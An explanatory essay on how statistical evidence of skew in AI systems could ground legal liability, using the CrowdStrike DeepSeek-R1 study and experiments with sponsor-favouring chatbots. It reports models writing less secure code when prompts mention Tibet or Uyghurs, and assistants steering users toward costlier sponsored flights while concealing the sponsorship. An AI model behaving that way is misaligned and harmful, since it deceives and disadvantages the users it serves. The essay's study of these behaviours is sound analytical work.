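# When statistical evidence of AI misbehaviour should lead to legal liability

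## Misbehaviour that shows only across many cases

To gather statistical evidence of misbehaviour by an artificial intelligence (AI) system, an investigator sends it thousands of requests, or obtains the records of thousands of past ones, and counts how often its answers favour a group, a seller or a cause. The count can reveal favouritism even when nobody would object to any single answer. US courts have decades of experience with statistics about human decisions, for example in employment discrimination and voting rights cases, but much less with AI systems. It remains unsettled when a pattern in a system's answers should lead to liability. A company is liable when the law holds it responsible for a wrong, so that a court can order it to pay compensation or change what it does. That company may be the *developer*, which builds the system, or the *deployer*, which uses it on or for other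 people.

An *aggregate skew* is a systematic bias in a system's outputs that shows when someone counts many cases, though each output looks acceptable alone. A hiring tool might reject some applicants slightly more often than others who are equally qualified. A shopping assistant might favour products whose sellers pay for placement.

Such a skew differs from an error in one output. If a chatbot invents a court decision, anyone can catch the error by looking the decision up. A skew also differs from random variation. Language models usually give different answers to the same request on different runs, so one user may get worse service than another by chance. Kaye and Stern (2025) explain in *Reference Guide on Statistics and Research Methods*, a chapter of the manual on scientific evidence for US judges, that a pattern due to chance is likely to "wash out" as more data come in. A skew persists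 and gets easier to see as the number of cases grows.

### The DeepSeek-R1 study

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, a language model that can write software. The US security firm CrowdStrike then tested whether politically sensitive words in a request made the model's code less secure, and published the results in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025).

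The researchers compiled 50 coding tasks in ten security-related categories, such as cryptography and database access. Each task came with the instruction "You are a helpful assistant that generates code", to which they added phrases irrelevant to the task. Some phrases named a kind of client ("for a financial institution"), others named a place or group ("based in Taiwan", "run by Uyghurs"), and many prompts combined the two. Including the instruction with nothing added, there were 121 configurations. Because answers vary from run to run, the researchers sent each task five times under each configuration, for a total of 30,250 prompts, or 250 per configuration. A second language model scored every answer from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable).

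DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19 per cent of cases when the instruction had no added phrase, and in 27.2 per cent when it mentioned an industrial control system "based in Tibet". In a batch of 250 answers, that is 68 vulnerable programs instead of about 48. CrowdStrike describes the rise as almost 50 per cent, but the published figures give 43 per cent.

Suppose a programmer in Lhasa receives one of those 68 files. She may well find the flaw, perhaps a password written straight into the code, but she can't tell from the file whether the same request without the word "Tibet" would have produced secure code. DeepSeek-R1 writes vulnerable code about one time in five even for a neutral request. She could delete the word and try again, but one secure result would prove little, because the answers change between runs anyway. To detect the skew, someone has to send many matched requests and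 count the flawed results. DeepSeek-R1 also declined 45 per cent of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans, but a person who meets a refusal knows it at once.

It is unclear why the model behaved this way. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code on purpose. It suggests "emergent misalignment", a side effect in which training a model towards one narrow behaviour makes it behave badly elsewhere. Chinese rules require AI services to adhere to "core socialist values", and training to meet them may have taught the model to associate words like "Uyghurs" with something negative, which then led it to write careless code. The Decoder's *Deepseek outputs weaker code on Falun Gong, Tibet, and Taiwan queries* suggests that the training data may also have held little good programming material from regions such as Tibet.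 Some of the variation may be unrelated to politics, since *The Language of Security* (2026) found that removing a single phrase from a prompt can significantly change how often open models write insecure code.

Some readers inferred intent from the research. *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* (Uren, 2025) quotes a US congressman who said it showed that the Chinese Communist Party "will use any tool at its disposal" against American security. But the research found only a difference in rates, which doesn't establish intent because it could also result from poor training or too little data.

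The study calls for caution for other reasons too. CrowdStrike sells security products and advertises them on the same page as the study. It also chose which configurations to report in detail, and Uren suspects it of picking a particularly bad one. A human annotator checked the scoring model on only 85 answers, fewer than one per configuration, and found it 91 per cent accurate at spotting vulnerable code. DeepSeek-R1 is also old for an AI model, so its failings are weak evidence about the models people use now. Still, the study is an excellent illustration of the evidence a court might one day have to consider.

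### Baseline, chance, size and power

Kaye and Stern explain the statistics with a coin. Somebody tosses it 1,000 times and gets 532 heads. Is the coin biased?

The answer starts from a *baseline*, the rate or behaviour one would expect if there were no skew. For a fair coin that is 500 heads, so this one produced 32 too many. Whether 32 is a lot depends on how far fair coins usually stray, and the measure of that is the *standard deviation*. For n tosses with probability p of heads it equals √(n × p × (1 − p)), here √(1,000 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 15.8 heads. The result therefore lies about two standard deviations from the baseline. (Statisticians would say "standard error" when they mean the likely chance error in an estimate; courts tend to use "standard deviation" for both.)

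A fair coin gives a result at least that far from the expected one, in either direction, in 4.6 per cent of such experiments. This percentage is the *p-value*. By convention, a result with a p-value below 5 per cent is *statistically significant*, meaning that it would be unlikely if there were no true difference. Two standard deviations correspond roughly to a p-value of 5 per cent. Kaye and Stern warn against treating 5 per cent as a strict cut-off.

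The size of a difference, called the *effect size*, is separate from its significance. It can be stated in percentage points or as a ratio of rates. The coin's effect size is 3.2 points. A coin that lands heads 50,400 times in 100,000 tosses is 2.5 standard deviations from the baseline. That result is more significant than the first, although the coin is off by only 0.4 points. Kaye and Stern make the same point with a company that hires 52 per cent of its male applicants and 49 per cent of its female applicants. With enough applicants, the p-value becomes tiny, but the gap is still three points.

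The opposite mistake is to read too much into a test that found no skew. *Power* is the chance that a test detects a skew of a given size if it exists. If a coin lands heads 53.2 per cent of the time, a test with 100 tosses will detect the skew at the 5 per cent level less than one time in ten, a test with 1,000 tosses about half the time, and a test with 10,000 almost always. If a company tests its system on 100 cases and reports no significant skew, that result gives a court very little evidence that the system has none.

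DeepSeek-R1 is harder to assess than a coin, first because somebody has to choose what to compare it with, whereas everyone knows how a fair coin behaves. Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* reports earlier figures from the same research, in which the model wrote flawed code for industrial control systems 22.8 per cent of the time when the request contained no political phrase. If those figures are comparable with the later ones, the industrial setting accounts for nearly half of the 8.2-point gap, and the mention of Tibet accounts for only 4.4 points.

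Chance is harder to rule out too. If the plain version and the Tibet version each rest on 250 independent answers, the gap between them is about 2.2 standard deviations, which is only just significant. The answers aren't fully independent, since they come from 50 tasks that the researchers repeated. There were also 120 configurations to compare with the plain one, and even if none of the phrases had any effect, about six would differ significantly at the 5 per cent level by chance. CrowdStrike reports that several did, and the ones it names mention Tibet, Uyghurs or Falun Gong. A real effect seems more likely, because chance results would not be expected to cluster on subjects sensitive to the Chinese government. A full table of rates would allow a firmer conclusion.

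### What a claimant has to prove

A person who brings a civil claim must make an initial showing, called a *prima facie case*, before the defendant has to answer. Without it, the claim fails. Lawyers use "burden of proof" for two duties. The *burden of production* is the duty to bring forward some evidence on a point. The *burden of persuasion* is the duty to convince the court on that point, and the party who bears it loses if the court remains unconvinced.

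In most civil cases, a party must prove its case by a *preponderance of the evidence*, which means showing that it is more likely than not to be true. English lawyers call this standard the balance of probabilities. The U.S. Supreme Court confirmed it as the American default in *E.M.D. Sales, Inc. v. Carrera* (2025), a dispute over overtime pay. The lower courts had required an employer to prove by "clear and convincing" evidence, a higher standard, that its sales representatives fell under an exemption. The justices unanimously held that a preponderance was enough, because it lets the two sides share the risk of error roughly equally. A higher standard applies only when a statute or the Constitution requires it or, in rare cases, when the government takes unusually coercive action.

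The employees had argued that employers should face the higher standard because they control much of the evidence. The U.S. Supreme Court replied that the same is true in cases under Title VII, the federal statute on employment discrimination, where the ordinary standard applies. Courts will probably reject the same argument from claimants who can't see an AI company's logs.

A p-value can't be translated into this standard. Statisticians compute it by assuming that chance alone is at work, so it can't also be the probability that chance alone is at work. Kaye and Stern cite a plaintiff in *Giles v. Wyeth* (2007) who made this mistake, arguing that a p-value of 15 per cent amounted to "85% certainty", well above more likely than not. That is like inferring that most men are US senators because most US senators are men. A significant result is evidence that chance is a poor explanation of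 the data, but the court still has to decide which of the other explanations is right.

Many people disadvantaged by an AI system's skewed decisions will never get to court. People who discriminate often reveal their prejudice through a remark or an openly hostile manner. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020) argue in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* that automated discrimination gives no such sign, so people may never learn that they were disadvantaged and have no basis for starting a claim. They are writing about EU law, and they say that courts there have relied mainly on intuition to recognise discrimination and have seldom used statistical tests.

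American federal cases fit this pattern. *Visible to the Court* (Yu and Hutson, 2026) reviewed 559 federal court opinions in disputes involving AI. Only 22, just under 4 per cent, concerned discrimination or bias. By comparison, 217 dealt with AI as a tool in the legal process itself, typically because a party had filed an AI-written document, which a judge can examine directly. The count of 22 is probably low, because the search required the words "artificial intelligence" in an opinion's first ten pages and suits that settle early may leave no opinion. Yu and Hutson conclude that outcomes depend less on where AI has done harm than on which harms existing statutes recognise.

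Even a claimant who can prove the skew may be unable to prove that it affected her, because a civil court usually decides what happened to one person and the evidence here covers only the group. Suppose the programmer in Lhasa sues over her flawed file, and the court accepts that the word "Tibet" accounts for the whole gap between 19 and 27.2 per cent. Out of every 1,000 files that programmers in her position receive, 272 are vulnerable. About 190 would have been vulnerable anyway, and 82 are extra. If the word never removes flaws, the chance that her file is one of the extra ones is 82 in 272, or 30 per cent. She loses because she must show that this is more likely than not. The other programmers with flawed files and no better evidence lose for the same reason, although the court accepts that 82 of the 272 would have received sound code if the system had ignored the word.

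## When discrimination law makes a skew unlawful

The programmer in Lhasa loses because an ordinary claim depends on what happened to her own file. Discrimination law can treat a skewed practice as a wrong in itself, but it applies only to some skews. The main US statutes cover employment, housing, credit and programmes that receive federal money, and they protect listed traits such as race, sex, religion and age. They therefore do not prohibit a shopping assistant from favouring sellers who pay for placement.

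These statutes offer two routes to liability. Under *disparate impact*, a company is liable, even without proof of intent, for a neutral practice that disproportionately burdens a protected group and has no adequate justification. *Disparate treatment* means treating someone worse because of a protected trait. Lawyers usually call it intentional discrimination, and statistics can help prove the intent.

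### Liability without intent

Duke Power, an electricity company, ran a plant in North Carolina where Black employees could work only in the lowest-paid department. In July 1965, on the day Title VII took effect, the company began requiring new employees in the better departments to pass two aptitude tests as well as hold a high school diploma. About 34 per cent of white men in the state had finished high school, compared with 12 per cent of Black men. The trial court found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the Black employees in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). Neither requirement had much to do with doing the jobs well, and the justices held that Congress had directed the statute at "the consequences of employment practices, not simply the motivation".

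Suppose an employer buys a screening model that favours degrees from certain universities. Fewer Black applicants hold those degrees, and the degrees don't predict job performance. Under *Griggs*, the employer can be liable even if nobody noticed the skew.

The Court later made such claims harder to win. In *Wards Cove Packing v. Atonio* (1989), workers at an Alaskan salmon cannery showed that the unskilled jobs went mostly to non-white workers and the skilled ones mostly to white workers. The justices held that this comparison wasn't enough, because claimants must identify the particular practice that causes a disparity. They also held that claimants must prove that the practice had no business justification. Congress responded with the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which still required claimants to identify a practice but made the employer prove the justification. The Act also wrote disparate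 impact liability, which had previously rested on the Court's reading of Title VII, into the text of the statute.

Other statutes have no such passage, so the Court has had to decide whether their wording covers effects. In *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005), a city in Mississippi had given proportionally larger raises to police officers with less than five years' service, who tended to be younger. The Court held that the federal age discrimination statute allows impact claims. The older officers still lost, because the city had a reasonable motive unrelated to age, which was to match the pay of nearby police forces. Age is one of the grounds in *Mobley v. Workday*, a lawsuit over AI software that screens job applicants.

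In *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the Fair Housing Act also allows impact claims. A Dallas group had complained that the state gave too many tax credits for low-income housing to developments in Black neighbourhoods and too few to those in white suburbs. The Court required strong proof that the defendant's policy caused the disparity, and warned that liability for a statistical disparity alone would raise "serious constitutional questions". Opponents of impact liability have relied on that warning since.

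### Statistics as evidence of intent

In 1971 the trucking company T.I.M.E.-D.C. employed 1,828 long-distance drivers, of whom eight were Black and five had Spanish surnames. The federal government sued, and in *International Brotherhood of Teamsters v. United States* (1977) the Supreme Court accepted that the company had discriminated on purpose. This kind of claim, called *pattern or practice*, requires proof that discrimination was the employer's regular way of operating rather than a series of isolated incidents. The government supported its statistics with witnesses who described over 40 specific instances of discrimination, which in the Court's phrase brought "the cold numbers convincingly to life".

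With an AI system, the regularity would be easy to show because one model handles every application, but intent would be much harder to prove. Managers at the trucking company made the hiring decisions themselves, so a nearly all-white workforce supported an inference about their intent. A skewed model supports a weaker inference about the people who built it, chose it or kept it running. As with the insecure code that DeepSeek-R1 wrote for Tibet, poor training data may explain the pattern just as well as a hostile purpose. A claimant would want evidence like the witness testimony in *Teamsters*, perhaps internal messages in which staff discussed the skew and decided not to fix it.

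### When only the name changes

Auditors can also gather evidence through a *paired audit*, in which they submit two inputs that differ in one feature, such as a name, and compare the outputs. This evidence may avoid the need to guess at anybody's purpose. Suppose an employer lets a language model reject job applicants, and an auditor finds that it rejects some résumés under a name common among Black Americans but advances the same résumés under a name common among white Americans. Nobody at the employer or the developer wanted this. Has the employer committed disparate treatment?

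The legal consequences of a skew depend heavily on whether it is classed as disparate impact or as intentional discrimination (disparate treatment). Title VII lets an employer defend a practice with a disparate impact as a business necessity, but allows no such defence for intentional discrimination. It also reserves compensatory and punitive damages for intentional discrimination. The federal agencies that have stopped pursuing disparate-impact claims still enforce the ban on intentional discrimination.

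The argument that this is disparate treatment starts from *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), in which the Supreme Court held that employers who fire people for being gay or transgender discriminate by sex. Title VII forbids decisions made "because of" a protected trait. The Court's test is to change one thing at a time and see whether the outcome changes. If it does, that thing is a *but-for cause*. An auditor can actually run this test on a model, while for a human manager it is a thought experiment.

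An employer may also be liable even if it doesn't know which applicants belong to a protected group. The Court in *Bostock* imagined a job application with a single box to tick for anyone who is Black or Catholic, and said that an employer who rejects everyone who ticks it breaks the law even if it avoids learning any applicant's race. The claimant doesn't need to show ill will either. In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), a utility lost because it made women pay more into its pension fund, though its reason was that women live longer on average. The federal appeals court in Boston went further in *Thomas v. Eastman Kodak* (1999), holding that evaluations influenced by unthinking racial stereotypes can be disparate treatment even if the employer never consciously considered race.

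This argument preserves the line between treatment and impact. Duke Power would also have turned away a white applicant without a diploma, so changing only the applicant's race would not have changed the outcome. The model in the example applies different standards to identical résumés, which is hard to describe as a neutral practice.

The employer's best reply also comes from *Bostock*, which treats intent as a separate requirement. Showing that race caused a decision doesn't show that anybody intended to treat people differently by race. The utility in *Manhart* knew it was charging women more, and the imagined employer chose to put the box on the form, but an employer that buys a screening model has chosen only to screen applicants. Its lawyers would add that names also suggest social class, age and religion, so a changed answer may show only that the model responded to one of those.

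Randomness complicates the claim further. If a model rejects an applicant on every run under her own name and accepts her on every run under another, the name caused her rejection. But most language models are less consistent. Suppose the model rejects her in 46 of 100 runs under her own name and 40 of 100 under the other. The name then accounts for 6 of every 46 rejections, or about 13 per cent, so, like the programmer in Lhasa, she can't show that it probably caused hers. The 1991 Act helps her somewhat, because it makes an employer liable when race was a "motivating factor", even if other factors also contributed. But she can't recover damages if the employer proves that it would have rejected her anyway, and a court might doubt that software has motives.

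A paired audit alone probably doesn't prove disparate treatment by an employer that didn't know about the skew. The claim becomes much stronger if the employer sees the results and keeps using the model, because it is then knowingly applying a standard that varies with race, just as the utility in *Manhart* knowingly applied one that varied with sex. Unfortunately, this gives employers a reason not to audit their models.

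The same rules protect everyone. Marlean Ames, a heterosexual woman, said that her employer had passed her over for a promotion and then demoted her in favour of gay colleagues. Because she belonged to a majority group, the lower courts required extra evidence that her employer was the unusual kind that discriminates against the majority. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that requirement in *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025). A white or male applicant whom a model marks down can therefore use a paired audit on the same terms as anybody else. *Ames* concerned disparate treatment, but the same principle probably applies to disparate impact claims, since the Court in *Griggs* also referred to groups "minority or majority".

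### The constitutional argument

Opponents of disparate impact say that it pushes employers into discrimination that the Constitution forbids. The Justice Department adopted this view on 9 June 2026, when its Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, published *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, had asked the office whether its approach to disparate impact was constitutional.

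The Constitution bars the government from discriminating by race and from pressing others to do so. But almost every job requirement disadvantages one group more than another. The law professor Gail Heriot has promised $10,000 to the favourite charity of anyone who can show her an exception from a real case. According to the FTC's *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and "Unfair Discrimination" Claims*, she hasn't had to pay. An employer that fears a lawsuit over any disparity therefore has reason to track the racial makeup of its workforce and adjust it by making decisions based on race.

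New Haven, Connecticut, gave its firefighters a promotion exam on which white candidates did better, then threw out the results because it feared a disparate impact claim. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that throwing them out was disparate treatment, because the city lacked a "strong basis in evidence" for thinking it would have been liable for disparate impact if it had used them. Justice Scalia predicted that a "war between disparate impact and equal protection" would come sooner or later.

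The Office of Legal Counsel reads Congress's 1991 text narrowly to avoid concluding that it is void. On this reading, a disparity matters only as a way to expose practices that probably reflect intentional discrimination. Employers could justify a practice by showing that it is a rational way to serve a valid business purpose, and aptitude tests and background checks would count as job-related from the start. The office relies heavily on *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026). In that case, the Supreme Court read a section of the Voting Rights Act to impose liability only when circumstances give rise to a "strong inference" of intentional discrimination, although Congress had amended that section to cover discriminatory results.

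In *The Office of Legal Counsel's Opinion on the "Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability"* (2026), the National Women's Law Center (NWLC), an advocacy group, responded that nobody is liable for a disparity alone. The claimant must connect it to a particular practice, and the employer can still win by showing that the practice predicts who will do the job well. Removing a pointless requirement also gives no one a racial preference. If an employer stops checking credit histories that have nothing to do with the job, applicants with old debts benefit, whatever their race. The NWLC sees *Callais* as a case about voting, which has its own constitutional amendment and case law.

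The office's position is a weak reading of Title VII. In *Griggs*, the Court imposed liability despite a finding of no intent, and Congress then wrote disparate impact into the statute without mentioning intent. The office replies that Duke Power's conduct was suspicious, because the company had segregated jobs and introduced a test on the day the law took effect. That is a fair point, but the justices didn't rest their decision on it. *Callais* is the better reason to take the office's argument seriously, because it shows that the present Court is willing to read intent back into a civil rights statute.

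For AI, the dispute matters most when a company tries to fix a skew. Suppose an employer finds that its screening model rejects Black applicants more often, and switches to an equally accurate model with a smaller gap. Supporters of impact liability would say the switch removes a needless barrier. But the Office of Legal Counsel maintains that even a race-neutral change is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to change the racial balance. If courts agreed, a company could face a claim for correcting the skew as well as for leaving it in place. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the opinion could make it harder for employers to decide whether to keep testing for bias.

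Requiring intent would also exclude most AI skews from liability. Free Press, a media advocacy group, argues in *The FTC Has Joined the Trump Administration's War on Racial Justice* that most algorithmic models aren't designed to discriminate and simply reflect their data and their builders' design choices. If so, impact liability is the part of discrimination law that fits them best.

### What the federal government has withdrawn

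The opinion came a year into a wider campaign against disparate impact liability. On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate this liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". According to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program, the order directed all agencies to give low priority to enforcing it. The order also directed the Justice Department and the EEOC to review their open cases, and the Attorney General to determine whether federal law overrides state laws that impose the same liability.

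The campaign has had its greatest legal effect on Title VI, which bans discrimination by race, colour or national origin in federally funded programmes, including those at many hospitals and universities. Since *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), individuals have been able to sue under Title VI only for intentional discrimination. Disparate-impact claims therefore depended on agencies enforcing their own rules. The Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rule with effect from 10 December 2025, without inviting public comment (Hartz, Henthorne and colleagues, *DOJ Eliminates Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VI. What's Next?*, 2025). The Department of Transportation followed on 10 June 2026 and the Department of Labor on 1 July, according to HR Law Watch. The Education Department dropped its disparate-impact rule later in July (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate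 impact rule*, 2026).

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued its own rule on 24 July, effective immediately. LeadingAge, an association of providers of services for older people, concludes that anyone with an impact claim against a federally funded body is now "effectively without recourse under Title VI". Suppose a hospital's software offers extra care to Black patients less often than to equally sick white patients, without anyone intending it. Under Title VI, the patients can't sue over the disparity alone, and HHS won't act on it.

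The law is less clear for consumer credit. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) bans discrimination against applicants for credit, but its text doesn't mention effects. For decades Regulation B, the federal rule that implements it, recognised an "effects test". On 22 April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) published a final rule that removes the test and states that ECOA doesn't allow impact claims, according to the law firm Steptoe. State attorneys general had told the bureau that the statute, properly read, must allow them, the law firm Orrick (2025) reported. American Banker's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* quotes Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) under President Biden, as saying in 2024 that every court to face the question had accepted such claims. A borrower can still ask a court to follow those earlier decisions.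 The new rule is less of an obstacle than it would once have been, because since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute.

Husch Blackwell's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact and "Unfair Discrimination" Enforcement* reports that the FTC, which protects consumers across most of the economy, announced on 7 August 2026 that it would stop bringing impact claims. American Banker adds that the vote was 2–0 and that the commission also stopped enforcing three earlier settlements with car dealers. The FTC also said it would bring no discrimination claims of any kind under Section 5 of its founding statute, a less noticed change that may matter more for AI. Since 2022 the commission had argued that discrimination could be an "unfair" practice under Section 5, which applies to most businesses. That theory, which the FTC now rejects,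 might have covered a chatbot or shopping assistant that served some groups worse, even outside employment, housing and credit.

Housing law has changed least so far. On 14 January 2026, the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) proposed to repeal its rules on disparate impact under the Fair Housing Act. Lehman (2026) notes in *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice* that HUD doesn't deny that the Act allows disparate impact claims, but wants courts to work out the details without a rule. In August, HUD (2026) also proposed to remove disparate impact from its Title VI rules and reopened the January proposal for comments, with an October deadline. The January proposal still appears to be pending. If HUD adopts it, *Inclusive Communities* will still bind the lower courts, but Lehman expects them to disagree on how to apply it, and this would make cases longer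 and costlier.

### What survives

Agencies can't repeal statutes, so private claimants can still bring impact claims under Title VII, the age discrimination statute and the Fair Housing Act. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* explains that the June opinion binds only the EEOC, not the courts. The opinion doesn't address age claims, because the Constitution doesn't give age the special protection it gives race. If an AI system marks down an older employee for promotion, the constitutional argument therefore hardly affects that employee's claim. It is disputed whether older job applicants can bring impact claims under the age statute, but federal appeals courts held in *Villarreal v. R.J. Reynolds* (2016) and *Kleber v. CareFusion* (2019) that they can't.

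The federal retreat still affects private claimants. Employees must file a complaint with the EEOC before they can sue under Title VII, and the agency can investigate it for free. If it won't pursue disparate impact, they must obtain the records and pay for the statistics themselves. The EEOC has also begun to withdraw its advice to employers. In October 2026 it voted to rescind its guidance on applicants with criminal records (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*). Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the agency has sent the White House a proposal to withdraw decades-old guidelines on hiring practices.

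State law may matter most for AI in the near term. California, Illinois, New Jersey and New York have written disparate impact into their laws, according to American Banker. AFSA's *September White Paper* (2026) notes that a similar effort in Delaware stalled. Fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance on 17 September 2026 saying they would continue to enforce civil rights protections in housing, lending, employment, education and healthcare, according to NFHA (2026), an alliance of fair housing groups.

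Massachusetts has already applied its law to a company's use of AI. According to Steptoe, its attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with a student loan company in July 2025, based partly on the risk that the company's AI models would disadvantage Black, Hispanic and non-citizen applicants. Because the company settled, no court decided what the statistics proved. The settlement also covered other alleged violations, so the sum doesn't show what the AI skew alone would have cost.

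### Indirect discrimination in the UK and EU

The counterpart of disparate impact in UK and EU law is *indirect discrimination*. Under Great Britain's Equality Act 2010, a "provision, criterion or practice" is indirectly discriminatory if it puts people who share a protected trait at a particular disadvantage, unless the defendant shows that it is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. The EU's equal treatment directives use a similar test. Both systems also cover racial discrimination in goods and services, so they can apply to consumer products that the US statutes on employment, housing and credit don't cover.

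In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), ethnic minority candidates passed a civil service promotion test at about 40 per cent of the rate of white candidates, and no one knew why. The UK Supreme Court held that the claimants didn't have to explain the disparity, but did have to show that the test put their group at a disadvantage and that they had suffered it by failing. The employer could still justify the test, or show that a particular candidate had failed for an unconnected reason, such as not turning up. Unexplained disparities are likely to be common with AI, and applicants who can't see inside a model would benefit from the same approach.

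British law may also treat the résumé example more strictly. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), a council let people of pensionable age swim free. Women then reached that age at 60 and men at 65, so a man of 61 had to pay while his wife, also 61, didn't. The House of Lords held that this was direct discrimination, the British counterpart of disparate treatment, because he would have swum free but for his sex. The council's kind motive made no difference. On that reasoning, an employer whose model rejects a résumé because of the race that a name suggests might be liable without any finding of intent, and it couldn't defend the model as proportionate. But the council's rule tracked sex exactly. When the rule behind a decision is less obvious, British courts ask what led the decision-maker to act, consciously or not. It is unclear whose reasons they would examine when software makes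 the decision.

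## Deception, fraud and collusion shown by statistics

If a chatbot talks a traveller into a sponsor's expensive flight, she has no discrimination claim unless the recommendation depended on her race, sex or another protected trait. The EU's new product liability rules wouldn't help her either, since they cover injury and damage to property or data but not overpayment. She would need another legal claim, and in US law the main candidates are deceptive or unfair business practices, fraud, and collusion between competitors. Statistics can help to prove all of these, but usually only alongside other evidence.

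### Chatbots that favour sponsors

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots*, tested how readily language models put a sponsor ahead of the user. They set up 23 models as assistants on a flight-booking site and named three sponsoring airlines in softly worded instructions. One version asked the model to "try to guide customers" towards the sponsors, which left it free to recommend something else. A user then asked for a flight from New York to Mumbai, and the model chose between a sponsored flight and a much cheaper one on a similar schedule. The researchers ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of customer, and drew the sponsors at random so that a model's preference for certain airlines couldn't explain the results.

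Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time, although it cost almost twice as much. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83 per cent of trials, GPT-5.1 in about 50 per cent and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28 per cent. The models recommended the sponsored flight more often to customers who seemed well off (64 per cent) than to those who seemed poor (49 per cent).

Few of these customers would have noticed, because a $1,300 ticket to Mumbai looks normal to someone who hasn't seen the cheaper one. In a second experiment, the user asked to book a particular flight and the model could mention a sponsored alternative. The researchers found no false statements about cost, duration or stopovers, but when models mentioned the sponsored flight, they failed to disclose the sponsorship 65 per cent of the time on average.

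Small choices in the testing software can change such figures enormously. Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the experiments in May 2026 on twelve models, ten of them open-weight models that anyone can download. Like the original team, they used another language model to judge the answers, and their first attempt failed in three ways that they noticed only because the results disagreed with the published ones:

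- They had limited the length of the judge's output. One judge used up its allowance on reasoning and gave no verdict, so the measured rate of sponsored recommendations was 4.7 per cent when they expected about 65.
- Several models put their answers in an unexpected data field, and the software stored blanks.
- The judge could read the models' private reasoning. When it found the word "sponsoring" there, it concluded that the model had told the customer, and the measured rate of concealment was 3 per cent when they expected about 96.

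An expert witness who made the first mistake could honestly tell a court that the skew barely existed.

With the errors fixed, the open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 47 per cent of the time on average, and the two OpenAI models 53 per cent. Maier and colleagues conclude that the central claims hold. That is fair for the general finding, but only three of their twelve models exceeded 50 per cent, so the count of 18 in 23 depends a lot on which models are sampled. GPT-4o, which was in both studies, fell from about 71 per cent to 45. Maier and colleagues suspect that OpenAI changed the model between the studies.

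In both studies, the researchers wrote the sponsorship instructions themselves, so neither shows that a company has done this. The experiments show what would probably happen if a booking site gave its assistant similar instructions.

### Did the buyers lose anything?

A buyer can be steered without being worse off. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tried to measure the harm from such steering with 2,012 regular readers of e-books. Each participant picked a book to receive after the study, and the researchers secretly chose a fifth of the books at random to be "sponsored". When participants used an ordinary search page with sponsored books at the top, 22.4 per cent chose one, about what chance would produce. The share rose to 61.2 per cent among those who talked to a chatbot instructed to promote the sponsored books, and only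 22.3 per cent of the people in this chatbot group reported noticing any bias.

The researchers then offered everyone $1 in place of the book. If the chatbot had talked people into books they didn't want, more of them should have taken the dollar. But between 30 and 39 per cent of each group kept the book, with no significant differences between groups. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and repeated the offer, the share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups that had used a persuasive chatbot, and hardly at all in the search group.

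Salvi and colleagues infer that the chatbots genuinely convinced participants. The experiment is too weak to establish the stronger claim a defence lawyer would make, that nobody was harmed. With about 400 people in each group, it had roughly a one-in-three chance of detecting a 5-percentage-point drop in the share who kept their book. The active persuasion also changed the choice of only about a third of participants, so a 5-point drop overall would mean a drop of about 15 points among the people it affected. The stakes were also low, because the books were free and the chatbot picked from titles that already matched the request, whereas someone who pays double for a flight loses hundreds of dollars.

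### Deception

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Only the FTC can enforce it, but the states have similar statutes, and most of them let consumers sue.

Under the FTC's test for deception, a statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably and if it is *material*, meaning that it would probably affect what they do (FTC 2016). The FTC doesn't need to measure a loss or prove that the company meant to mislead anyone. In its 1983 statement on deception, it reasoned that a material misleading claim is likely to cause injury because consumers would probably have chosen differently without it. The e-book experiment's finding that persuasion changed people's choices therefore matters much more here than its finding on harm.

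The easiest case is a company that promises impartial advice. In 2020 the FTC accused LendEDU, a website that compared student loans and other financial products, of advertising its rankings as objective while selling the top places. LendEDU paid $350,000 to settle the case, which also covered fake reviews. The wrong was the false claim of objectivity, which a reader couldn't have detected from one ranking because the lender in first place might have deserved it. If a booking site advertised "unbiased advice", the sponsorship instruction would prove the claim false, and a count like that of Wu and colleagues would show that the instruction worked.

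Statistics matter more when the company doesn't know that its assistant favours sponsored options. Wu and colleagues also told models to act only in the customer's interest, and GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini generally recommended the sponsored flight even more, often in over 90 per cent of trials. A company that gave this instruction and advertised that its assistant puts customers first would be making a false claim in good faith. Its internal documents would show good intentions, so the main evidence against it would be how often the assistant recommended sponsored options.

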